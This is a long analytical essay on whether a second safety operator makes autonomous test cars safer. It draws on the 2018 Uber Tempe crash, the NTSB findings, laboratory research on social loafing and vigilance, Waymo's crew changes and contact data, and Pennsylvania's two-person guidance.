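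In a separate, blunter statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, also accused Uber's managers of complacency for deciding that they could do without a dedicated observer "since everything was going so well". The company documents obtained by the New York Times suggest that the car was performing less well than that, although they date from about five months after the decision.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB described an inevitable loss of vigilance, then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The objection has some force, since a company that relies on people to do something they do badly should expect them to fail. It is weaker in this case because the operator chose to stream a television programme and started it before the car reached the road.

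The criminal case also centred on Vasquez. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (The Express Tribune), and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have stopped in time.

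### How well the crash supports that conclusion

In this crash, the workload argument is the least relevant of the NTSB's arguments about the second operator, because Vasquez had long since stopped using the tablet.

The argument about redundancy is stronger, though the time budget limits it. It also applies to a safeguard that needed no extra person. Volvo sold this model with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched both off whenever its own software was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands.

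Volvo later simulated the crash with its automatic braking system switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle across 20 runs. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 runs the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was supposed to prevent or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, in the UK, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard car of the same model either avoided it or slowed down significantly. In those last seconds, automatic braking would probably have been more dependable than a tagger, who might have been looking at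 a laptop.

The crash counts most clearly against leaving one operator alone without oversight. Uber had a camera pointing at each operator. It told the NTSB that managers checked the video at random, but infrequently and usually after a report of a possible violation. It kept records only when a check found a violation, so, as IEEE Spectrum noted, it could not document when managers had looked. A few randomly chosen minutes of video from this trip would probably have revealed the problem. If Vasquez had behaved the same way on previous shifts, regular checks might have stopped her earlier, and Uber could have made them without paying for a second person in every car.

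Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although, according to the NTSB, Uber's disciplinary policy called for dismissal. The NTSB does not break these cases down by crew size.

Even such a breakdown might mislead, because most checks followed a report. Removing the colleague in the next seat could therefore have increased phone use while reducing the number of cases Uber discovered.

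The timing of the crash is also weak evidence about the effect of working alone. Uber's announced mileage suggests that its cars had driven about a million miles when it began to remove the second operator, and about two million more by March 2018. Even if crew size made no difference, a single fatal crash in those three million miles would have had about a two-in-three chance of happening after the change. The NTSB also lists two earlier incidents in which a test car in autonomous mode hit something, but it does not say how many people were aboard. In one, the car hit a bent bollard, and in the other, it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

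### Two operators again

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018 with two people in every car, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and at no more than 25 mph. This was a larger crew than Pennsylvania's guidance called for at that speed. Uber also trained the two to communicate, which could save time when one had to warn the other.

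Adding a second person was one of many changes Uber made. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second hold from its own software, and programmed the software to allow for pedestrians away from crosswalks and to store their past positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software detected Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company also added alerts for operators who looked away and shortened their time at the wheel. A good safety record after December 2018 could have come from any of these changes, or from driving more slowly.

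The lower speed also made a second person more useful. At 25 mph, with the same brakes and road surface, the car would need about 23 feet to stop. If either person noticed a pedestrian 243 feet ahead, they would have about six seconds before full braking had to begin, compared with 2.7 seconds at 44 mph. Six seconds is enough for a tagger to hesitate, speak and be heard in time, though a lone operator would also benefit from the extra seconds.

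## Do two people watching automation notice more than one?

Two people notice more than one only if they miss different things and neither watches much less carefully because the other is there. In a test car, the second person must also warn the operator in time.

### How much a second watcher could add

If each person misses a share p of hazards and their lapses are independent, both will miss a share p² of them. If their lapses tend to coincide, that share rises to p² + r·p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their lapses. It is 0 when the lapses are unrelated and 1 when the two people always miss the same hazards. Vasquez spent 34 percent of moving time looking down in Tempe. If two inattentive operators each missed that share of hazards, both would miss 12 percent of hazards with independent lapses and 23 percent with r at 0.5.

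The hazards that an event tagger sees and the operator misses make up (1 − r)·p(1 − p) of the total. If a share q of the tagger's warnings lead to action in time, the crew fails to deal with a share p − q(1 − r)·p(1 − p) of all hazards. Halving q therefore increases this share by as much as raising r from 0 to 0.5.

| Lapses | Warnings that lead to action in time | Hazards the crew fails to deal with | Individual miss rate that cancels the gain |
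|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | All | 12% | 58% |
| Correlated, r = 0.5 | All | 23% | 46% |
| Independent | Half | 23% | 46% |
| Correlated, r = 0.5 | Half | 28% | 40% |

People may watch less carefully in company, so the last column gives the individual miss rate at which a crew of two would do no better than a lone operator who misses 34 percent. If lapses are independent and warnings always work, each person's miss rate would have to rise from 34 to 58 percent. If half the warnings come too late and the lapses are correlated, a rise to 40 percent is enough.

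These inputs are illustrative. The values of r and q are guesses, and time spent looking down is not a miss rate, because a hazard that stays in view for ten seconds can outlast a short glance down. Giving both people the same miss rate also overstates how much a tagger notices while spending much of the drive typing. But the table shows that the operator's attention matters a great deal. Under the assumptions in the bottom row, a companion who never spotted a hazard would be just as useful if their presence cut the operator's misses from 34 to 28 percent.

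In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman repeats three warnings from Scott Sagan's work on guarding nuclear sites. Safeguards meant to be independent often share a weakness. A DC-10 airliner, for example, lost all three of its hydraulic lines together because they ran through the same part of the fuselage. People also check less thoroughly when they know that others are checking, and a backup tempts them to take more risks. In a test car, both people look through the same windscreen into the same glare, so the correlation between their misses, r, is unlikely to be zero.

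Sagan also calculated the effect of people making less effort when others share the work, according to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016). If this reduced each person's reliability by about 15 percent, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would eventually do worse.

### Two-person crews in a simulated cockpit

The closest laboratory parallel to Uber's original crews comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simplified desktop flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response. The experimenters told the students that the aid was very reliable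 but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" worked the joystick and buttons. The "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Much like the co-pilot, an event tagger with a laptop watches part of the time and relies on someone else to act.

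On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. Training students about these errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) reports the same conclusion, that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

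"Equally likely" is a little too strong, because the experiment could have failed to detect a small benefit. A person who misses 1.85 of six events misses 31 percent. Two such people with independent lapses would both miss about 10 percent, or 0.6 events, and with 48 crews of each size the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. But the scores varied so much that a difference of less than about 0.7 events could easily have been indistinguishable from chance, and the assumptions in the bottom row of the table would produce a gain of only about 0.3. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating two people as independent detectors, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a second person helps somewhat.

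In an earlier experiment in Skitka's report, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid did not announce, while students without one missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Automation had reduced the students' attention to the gauges, and adding a co-pilot in the later experiment did not noticeably restore it.

Lack of time probably does not explain the failure. Each gauge stayed in its danger zone for ten seconds, long enough for a co-pilot to speak and a pilot to press a button. A tagger in a test car at 44 mph would usually have less time, so the task is harder in that respect. But a street is easier to watch casually than a row of gauges, and the students had only course credit at stake.

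In a parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, two-person crews of professional pilots made the same kinds of error, so neither professional experience nor a colleague had eliminated them. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the simulation cannot show whether two professionals did better than one.

### Social loafing in a simulated control room

Two people might do no better than one because both overlook the same things, or because each makes less effort. Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing, and measure it by comparing people's work on a shared task with their own work alone, or with that of similar people working alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when detecting brief flashes on a screen.

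The usual explanation for loafing, from the psychologists Karau and Williams, is that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect an outcome they care about. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), loafing gets worse when nobody can evaluate the individual, the task seems unimportant, the colleague is doing well, or each person's contribution duplicates the other's. Several of these conditions hold when two people silently watch for the same rare failure.

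Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have studied duplicated monitoring since at least 2007, when Domeinski and colleagues found that people checked automation less often if they believed a crewmate was checking it too. But participants working alone in the early studies checked almost everything, so a pair could do little better. Cymek and colleagues designed their experiment so that they could compare pairs with people working alone.

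The 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals by doing mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on two sets of raw data within a few seconds. All 144 diagnoses were correct, although the experimenters had led participants to expect occasional errors. Some participants did everything alone. The others shared the supervision with a partner at the next desk, behind a movable wall, and were told that only the team's result would count.

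People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. People with a partner each checked 85, a quarter fewer. Counting diagnoses checked by either member, pairs averaged 125, more than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People working alone left 22 percent of the diagnoses unchecked. A member of a pair left 41 percent unchecked, and the pair as a whole left 13 percent. If the partners had worked as hard as people on their own and lapsed independently, both would have skipped the same diagnosis only about 5 percent of the time. At their actual rate of 41 percent, independent lapses would have coincided on 17 percent of the diagnoses, slightly more than the 13 percent observed. Reduced effort therefore accounts for the whole shortfall. That makes sense in a room where the partners could neither see nor speak to each other, but two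 people in a car share many more sources of distraction.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully offset the gain from a second person. But in their experiment, pairs left about two-fifths fewer diagnoses unchecked than lone workers did. The experiment was too small to establish whether that improvement was real. The reported statistics also suggest that they counted each pair's score twice, once for each member. If so, the uncertainty is larger than it appears.

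The change over time is more worrying for test cars. The pairs had a clear advantage in the first eight minutes, but it nearly disappeared as the lone workers improved and the people with partners gradually checked less. Test-car operators work for hours, so if partners' checking keeps declining at that rate, a trial lasting less than an hour would overestimate the value of a second person. But the decline might level off once partners settle into a routine.

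Each participant had two other jobs that nobody else was responsible for, so leaving some checks to a partner freed time for useful work. A safety operator has no other job while the car drives itself, so the participants were more like a tagger with notes to write than the person at the wheel.

### What individual feedback changes

The Berlin researchers also found that people loafed less when they expected feedback on their own monitoring. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. One group worked alone, another shared the monitoring with a crewmate, and a third shared it but expected the experimenters to track each person's monitoring and report back. People who shared the task without expecting feedback checked the automation less than both other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected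 failure.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared teams with people working alone in two experiments. Team members who expected only a team evaluation found 25 percent fewer automation failures than lone workers, and their combined score was no better than one person's. When team members expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as lone workers, and the team outperformed a single person. Participants did not need to receive this feedback during the task, only to expect it afterwards.

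A 25 percent drop from loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person when people are diligent, but only part of it when they are inattentive. Suppose a lone watcher catches 95 percent of failures. If two people each catch a quarter fewer and their lapses are independent, together they catch about 92 percent, slightly less than one person alone. If a lone watcher catches only 66 percent, the same drop leaves each person catching about 50 percent and the pair about 74 percent, which is still an improvement.

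In a car, late warnings and shared distractions could reverse that second result. If the operator and tagger each missed half the hazards, r were 0.5, and only half the tagger's warnings came in time, the two would fail to deal with 44 percent of the hazards, compared with 34 percent for the lone operator. A tagger who watches badly adds little, but the crew can do worse than one person only if the operator watches less carefully than before.

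For these reasons, a company that adds a second person should also make each person's attention visible. Driver-monitoring cameras could supply some of that feedback, but they measure where the eyes point, which can be misleading. *Lean back or lean in?* reports an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and the others checked boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot caught nearly 95 percent of the defects overall but missed five near the end. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and those working after the robot found 3.3.

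Both groups uncovered almost the whole of each board, took their time, and said that they had tried hard. Those who worked after the robot apparently gave less thought to the defects they looked at. Because the partner was a robot, the experiment is weak evidence of how two colleagues affect each other. It is more relevant to how an operator behaves towards a driving system that has already "inspected" the road and is usually right. A camera that records only gaze would probably rate such an operator as attentive.

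### Duplicating the watch or dividing the work

Two people who check the same thing are tempted to loaf because each person's work seems dispensable. When one drives and the other logs, neither can assume that the other will do their job. The logger's notes are also easy to check at the end of a shift, but if no hazard occurred, nobody can check whether the logger would have noticed one.

Uber's original two-person crews spared the person behind the wheel from logging, an advantage that the redundancy experiments do not measure. The logging did make the person in the passenger seat a less reliable lookout. In Skitka's experiment, adding a co-pilot who solved multiplication problems while monitoring produced no measurable gain in detection. But the pilots flying alone did not have to solve the problems, whereas Uber's lone operators took over the logging. If Skitka had given the problems to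 the lone pilots, they would presumably have missed more.

The backup monitoring role that Uber added after the Tempe crash improves the chance of catching a hazard, but it also creates the overlap in duties that encourages loafing. The tagger is probably more likely to loaf than the operator. Only the operator can brake, and an operator who misses a pedestrian is plainly responsible, while a tagger can say that watching the road was mainly the operator's job.

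*Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) found that a backup can strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on how people regard the backup and where they stand in the sequence of checks. People who felt more accountable worked more accurately and spent longer on the task. Cymek and Manzey (2022) found that when two people inspected chemical products in turn, the second became less thorough after seeing that the first made almost no mistakes. By the same reasoning, a tagger sitting beside an excellent operator may have little motivation to keep looking up.

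### Company and supervision

People sometimes perform simple, well-practised tasks better when others are present, an effect known as social facilitation. It works in the opposite direction from social loafing. On a monotonous watch, the benefit seems to depend on whether the companion can judge how well the person watching is doing.

In *Feedback effects and social facilitation of vigilance performance* (1969), Klinger asked 48 male students to watch a flashing light for 50 minutes and report the 20 flashes that were slightly brighter than the rest. Each student did this once alone and once beside another student, a week apart, and half did it alone first. Each had his own light, so neither could rely on the other to catch his misses. In one version, a buzzer sounded whenever a student missed a brighter flash, and his companion could hear it.

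| Average misses out of 20 | Alone | With a companion |
|---|---|---|
| No buzzer | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Buzzer after each miss | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Having a companion made no difference by itself. When a buzzer let the companion hear the student's mistakes, misses fell by more than two-fifths, and the improvement lasted all 50 minutes. The students did not achieve this by reporting bright flashes indiscriminately. Students who worked alone with the buzzer missed fewer flashes than those with a silent companion and no buzzer, so the buzzer appears to have helped them too. At least for this task, feedback would have been more useful to an employer than company.

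Nobody can install an equivalent buzzer in a test car, because a device that could identify the hazards an operator had missed would be a better detector than the car. A tagger can roughly substitute for it by noticing when the operator is looking at a phone or has not reacted to a cyclist. Klinger's results suggest that an operator would benefit less if they thought the tagger was absorbed in a laptop.

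Klinger cites experiments by Bergum and Lehr in which soldiers detected more missing lights when officers monitored them, but did no better in pairs than alone. The pairs could chat about anything except the display, and the conversation may have distracted them.

More recent experiments also found improvements, though mostly of a different kind. *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2017) found that people responded faster and raised fewer false alarms when a supervisor was present. *Facilitating Sustained Attention* (2018), by the same researchers, tested 132 people on a 24-minute watch. Participants raised fewer false alarms when someone was evaluating them, but showed no significant improvement when someone was merely present. *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload* (2018), with 100 participants, found that people also raised fewer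 false alarms, and found the work less demanding, when a companion worked independently on the same kind of task. They may have compared themselves with the companion even though nobody was formally judging them.

Fewer false alarms are a modest benefit in a test car, where a false alarm is an unnecessary takeover. That loses some data and perhaps annoys the driver behind, while a miss can kill someone. The reduction may also mean that people waited for stronger evidence before responding, which would make an operator slower to brake. The faster responses in the 2017 experiment are more encouraging. But none of these results shows that a silent passenger would help an operator notice a pedestrian. They also don't measure how a colleague might deter deliberate distraction like that in Tempe, since a volunteer has little opportunity to watch television during a 24-minute test.

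### Conversation

A passenger can also talk, and even trivial talk may help a driver stay attentive. Rice University's *New Rice U. research finds verbal prompts can make semi-automated driving safer* describes an experiment by researchers there and at Old Dominion University. Simple spoken questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year, helped drivers maintain attention in a partly automated car. Drory reported in 1985 that drivers who read out their odometer at intervals during a seven-hour drive also performed better than drivers who had no such task.

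*Driven to Discussion*, by Large, Burnett and colleagues, tested longer conversations with a digital assistant as a remedy for the fatigue that comes from having too little to do. Twenty people drove a simulator for two half-hour sessions in the early afternoon, when people are naturally sleepy, while a hidden person operated the assistant. Later work cites the study as evidence that an engaging conversation can counter fatigue at the wheel.

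Talking also takes attention away from the road. Phone conversations can narrow a driver's visual attention and slow reactions, although some studies of commercial drivers have linked them to a lower risk of accidents, perhaps because talking helped drivers stay awake on long journeys. Conversation with a tagger in the same car should distract the operator less, since the tagger can see a difficult junction coming and stop talking. An operator three hours into a night shift has more alertness to regain from conversation than one who has just started, and in heavy traffic it may only do harm.

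The subject of the conversation probably matters more than the amount. Call-outs in Uber's early crews gave the operator a reason to watch the road and let each person hear what the other had noticed. These conditions resemble those in which Klinger's companions and the Berlin teams were useful, because a person who stopped watching would soon fall silent or call things out late. None of these experiments tested call-outs, so their benefit is an inference. Constant calling could also become automatic, and it might mask a more urgent warning unless the crew reserved a distinct word for it.

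### Why airliners keep two pilots

In the 1950s, commercial airliners had a crew of five, according to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022): two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Technology gradually replaced the three specialists, starting with the radio operator as voice communications improved. Uber made a similar case for its tablet, but removing the note-taker left only one person in the car, while airlines still use two pilots.

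A second pilot does more than spot errors. Regulators certify airliners so that one pilot can land the aircraft if the other falls ill. With only one pilot, the aircraft would have to fly itself if that person could not, probably with help from someone on the ground. A test car has less need of a spare driver because it is easier to stop than an airliner, but its software is still being tested. A co-pilot also has a full set of controls and can take over without first persuading a colleague to act, whereas an event tagger cannot. Two-pilot crews are therefore weak support for putting a tagger in a car, and a better argument for giving the second person a brake.

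### What nobody seems to have measured in a test car

None of these experiments compared one- and two-person crews in an autonomous test car, and possibly no published experiment has. The participants were mostly students, the sessions seldom lasted an hour, and the signals were gauges, flashes and diagnoses instead of people crossing a road. The findings on evaluation are the most likely to apply to test cars, since they recur in tasks as different as watching a light and supervising a chemical plant. The size of the loafing effect there is much less certain, because an operator who might kill someone has a stronger reason to keep watching than a student has to click on raw data.

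A company with a test fleet could compare one-person and two-person crews by assigning them at random to the same routes and hours. Counting crashes would take far too long, but attention is easier to measure. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) combines data on the safety driver, the vehicle and its surroundings to classify attention as regular or low. Including the surroundings accounts for the fact that a busy junction demands more looking around than an empty road.

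Such a measure could show whether operators watch better with a colleague beside them, and whether the difference lasts through a shift. Measuring how much a tagger's warnings help would require staged hazards on a closed track, some visible early enough for a shout to help and others appearing too late. The company would also need to test lone operators with and without logging. Otherwise, it could not tell whether an improvement came from having a second person watch the road or from freeing the operator from the tablet.

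## What have other test fleets done, and how many people do rules require?

Developers and regulators have lacked measurements from real test cars, so they have chosen crew sizes by judgement, often soon after a crash. Waymo changed its crews several times in little more than a year. Pennsylvania asked for two people in test cars driven at higher speeds in 2018, then allowed cars with nobody at the wheel in 2024.

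| Date | Fleet | People in the car | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2017 | Waymo's most advanced cars, near Phoenix | Nobody in the driver's seat; an employee in the passenger or back seat | Preparing for a driverless taxi service |
| June 2018 | A Waymo test car in California | One operator, reportedly after a recent cut from two | No stated reason |
| After June 2018 | Waymo's night tests | Two | Response to a crash |
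| Autumn 2018 | Waymo's most advanced cars | An operator back at the wheel | Safety concerns |
| November 2018 | Waymo's wider fleet, day and night | Two | Keeping the operator alert |
| 2019 | All six developers testing in Pennsylvania, including Uber | Two | State guidance asked for two above 25 mph, with an exception |
| August to October, early in the COVID-19 pandemic | A low-speed shuttle for older and disabled people | One operator | Operator compulsory; limit of two people aboard |

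### Waymo removes people, then adds them

In October 2017, as Uber was finishing its move to single operators, Waymo began testing near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. An employee monitored the car from the back seat, according to the freight news site FreightWaves. About a year later, The Information reported that Waymo had put safety operators back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes because of safety concerns. Waymo had already limited the risk by running its most stable software in these cars and keeping them to about 60 square miles, roughly 5 percent of the Phoenix metropolitan area. It brought the operators back only weeks before its own deadline for launching a driverless taxi service, when it had strong commercial reasons to leave the seat empty.

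Other Waymo cars had kept an operator at the wheel. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* reports that in June 2018 one of these operators appeared to doze off on a freeway in Mountain View, California, after about an hour on the road. The operator's foot pressed the accelerator, which switched off the automated driving system. TaxiPoint's *Waymo's autonomous vehicle crashed after it's human backup driver fell asleep* (2018) describes a bell that signaled the change to manual driving and a second alert, but the operator responded to neither. The car hit the median, damaging a wheel and the front bumper, but nobody was hurt.

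The evidence that the operator was asleep comes from unnamed people who told The Information that they had seen the video. In its report to the Californian regulator, Waymo confirmed only that the driver switched off the system and "let the vehicle drift out of its lane". Jalopnik adds that Waymo, like Uber, had recently cut its crews from two people to one, but gives no date or source. Even if that is right, two crashes soon after two staffing cuts prove little unless we know how many miles each company drove with each crew size.

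In Tempe the software was driving and failed to recognise a pedestrian, whereas in Mountain View the operator disabled software that, as far as anyone has reported, was driving normally. The Mountain View crash could not have happened with nobody at the controls. A colleague in the passenger seat would have had an easier job than Uber's event tagger, because a sleeping operator is much easier to notice than a pedestrian in the dark. The colleague would also have heard the bell. But at 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet a second, so the colleague would have had to wake the operator before their foot moved.

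Waymo responded by putting two people in the car for all night tests. Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018) reports that the company had extended this to daytime tests by late November 2018, and describes the co-drivers as part of an effort to keep operators alert. In laboratory experiments, a silent companion did little to improve vigilance, but the participants were students who watched for an hour or less and had no reason to fall asleep. A second person probably helps most dependably by keeping the driver awake, since that doesn't require watching the road closely or giving a warning in the last two seconds.

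At the same time, Waymo also began installing cameras to detect drowsiness and hired Deborah Hersman, a former chairwoman of the NTSB, as its first safety chief. Any later improvement could have come from these measures as easily as from the co-drivers. Jalopnik reports that the crash had also led someone at a company meeting to raise concerns about contract operators spending too long on the road, and that the person was told operators could stop whenever they felt the need. Uber had said much the same about its own operators' breaks.

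Another collision that year involved an operator who was paying attention. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes how a test driver on El Camino Real in Mountain View took control after a car on the left moved abruptly towards the test car. The test car then collided with a motorcyclist, who was injured. A person who takes over in a hurry has little time to check the rest of the road, and a colleague in the car could have helped only by knowing where the motorcyclist was and saying so before the operator acted. In both collisions a human was responsible for the controls at impact. Operators therefore add some risk, which a company has to weigh against the crashes they prevent.

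### What Waymo's operators prevented

Waymo's figures for 2019 allow a rough estimate of that benefit. Schwall and colleagues report that operators prevented 29 contacts in 6.1 million miles, a count based on a two-step simulation. Waymo first reran its software from the moment of each takeover and checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped anyone else's recorded path. If it did, Waymo ran a second simulation in which the other road user could brake or swerve as a person typically would.

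The second step removes some false collisions. Suppose the test car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator sees that the pedestrian does not mean to cross, takes over and drives on, so the driver behind has no need to brake. In the first simulation, the test car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind hits it, although a real driver would have slowed too. The model of the other driver gives one fixed response to each situation, but real reaction times vary, so the true number of prevented contacts could be somewhat higher or lower than 29.

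Fewer than one takeover in a thousand led to a simulated contact, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. That is at least one every 210 miles on average, or about every seven hours at 30 mph, and the real interval may have been much shorter. Most of these takeovers had nothing to do with safety, but they interrupted the operator's monitoring.

The kinds of contact that operators prevented differ sharply from the kinds that happened anyway.

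| Type of contact | Happened | Prevented, according to the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the car | 1 | 2 |
| One vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on, or sideswipe from the opposite direction | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. A second person watching the road ahead could have done little about those. That leaves four contacts that an extra lookout might have prevented, or about one for every 1.5 million miles. If the operators could have avoided all four, they prevented 29 of 33 avoidable contacts, or 88 percent. Their success rate may have been higher, because the four include contacts nobody could prevent, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

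This suggests that a mature system left few ordinary contacts for a second lookout to prevent. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. None of the 47 real or simulated contacts would be expected to cause a severe injury, but 6.1 million miles without one is compatible with a true rate as high as one severe injury per two million miles. Uber's cars had driven only about three million miles when one killed Elaine Herzberg.

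The figures also combine all cars with an operator at the wheel, whether or not a co-driver sat alongside. Waymo had added co-drivers across its wider fleet only weeks before 2019 began, so two-person crews may account for part of that 88 percent. The study covers contacts that happened while the car was driving itself, so it probably leaves out crashes after a takeover, like the two in 2018. It therefore measures the benefits of having an operator better than the harms.

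Waymo's driverless trips are a small check on the simulations. The 29 simulated contacts and the 17 that happened with an operator at the wheel amount to one every 133,000 miles. At that rate, cars with nobody at the wheel would have had about half a contact in the 65,000 miles they drove between January 2019 and September 2020. They had one, which is consistent with the simulations, but one contact in so few miles is also consistent with many other rates. Waymo was also cautious about removing its operators. In early 2020, only 5 to 10 percent of its 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides had nobody at the wheel.

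### A lone operator on an unreliable vehicle

*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week trial of a less mature vehicle, a shuttle that took older and disabled people from two residential communities to a medical centre at no more than 18 km/h (11 mph). Pandemic rules allowed only two people aboard, and one had to be an operator, so a second operator would have left no room for a passenger.

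The operator had plenty to do. The shuttle braked hard without warning when it lost its satellite positioning signal. It mistook steam from manholes for solid obstacles, and it could not drive round a parked car. At some junctions it stopped until the operator decided it was safe to go. After driving round an obstacle by hand, the operator had to bring the shuttle back to within three metres of its route and ten degrees of the right heading before switching the automation back on. If the positioning system had failed in the meantime without the operator noticing, the shuttle could brake or turn sharply. It once swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator off the seat.

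Four operators shared this work over the 13 weeks. They learned when the shuttle tended to fail and began taking over in advance. They did not become complacent, which fits the simulator experiments in which people stayed alert while the automation kept making mistakes. But they found the work stressful and had to stay constantly vigilant, so an operator in this position needs help with the workload more than company.

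The seating made the operator's work harder. The operator sat on a spare seat with no backrest, and the screen showing satellite signal and sensor status was overhead, where it was hard to read while watching the road. A second person could have read the screen aloud, though moving it would have been simpler. That person might have been more useful looking after passengers. One passenger lost their balance during an emergency stop and suffered minor injuries despite gripping a support ring.

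These are the impressions of a few people on one slow vehicle, and the manufacturer refused to release operating data that would show how often they took over. The trial also had no two-person trips for comparison. It does show that low speed and a fixed route do not necessarily make an operator's job easy.

### Pennsylvania's two-person rule

Before the Tempe crash, Uber tested in Pittsburgh without any state guidance. Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, published guidance in July 2018, four months after the crash. Companies were to have a "secondary safety associate" in the car on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, according to Informed Infrastructure's *PennDOT Issues Guidance for Increased Safety Oversight of Highly Automated Vehicles*. A company could ask to use one person if it presented a plan for "enhanced performance driver training". Axios' *Amid AV safety concerns,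 regulators focus on humans behind the wheel* (2018) describes the guidance as requiring two drivers above 25 mph, without mentioning this exception.

The policy was also voluntary, because PennDOT needed the state legislature's approval to make it binding. Companies that complied could receive a one-year letter of authorisation, which the department could suspend or revoke. The letter seems to have been enough of an incentive, since all six developers testing in the state applied, according to the NTSB, and PennDOT asked each for more information before approving its application. In late 2019 all six had two people in their cars, so none was using the single-operator exception.

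The Tempe crash seems to have been the main evidence behind the rule. Members of the task force that wrote the rule told the NTSB that the crash and the way Uber ran its tests had significantly influenced them. That is a reasonable basis for caution but a poor one for choosing between a second person and extra training, since one crash involving a lone operator cannot show how well either would have worked.

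Whether the 25 mph threshold makes sense also depends on the second person's job. A car at 45 mph has more than three times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so a pedestrian it hits is far more likely to die. But if the second person is mainly there to shout a warning, the rule requires one at the speeds where a warning is least likely to come in time, as at Tempe. The threshold makes more sense if the second person is there to keep the operator awake and off the phone, which works at any speed and matters most when a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

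Training is a doubtful substitute for that, because practice alone does not cure complacency and a warning did not help Skitka's students notice more events. Better driving skills would help an operator brake or swerve effectively after noticing a hazard, and they might have helped on El Camino Real, but they would not have helped an operator who was asleep or watching television.

### Other states and the standards

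Other states required less. California's rules, which the state expanded in April 2018 to cover driverless cars, required a trained operator who was either driving or actively monitoring the car. As the NTSB describes them, they did not require a second person. Arizona imposed no special conditions on test cars with an operator inside, even after the Tempe crash. The NTSB pointed out in November 2019 that another company could still have tested there the same way Uber had.

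| State and date | With an operator | With no driver in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2019 | No special conditions | Written statement that the car meets a few basic requirements |
| California, 2018 rules | One trained operator | Separate permit; continuous remote monitoring |
| Pennsylvania, 2018 guidance | Two people above 25 mph, or one with enhanced training | Not allowed |
| Pennsylvania, law in force from 2023 | One licensed driver | Allowed for certified companies |

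By January 2019, California had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator and one, to Waymo, for testing without an operator. It also required companies to report each year how often the operator or the system disengaged the automation. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the system slower to disengage. The operator would then have to notice more failures without help, so the reporting rule can make the operator's job harder even though it doesn't address crew size.

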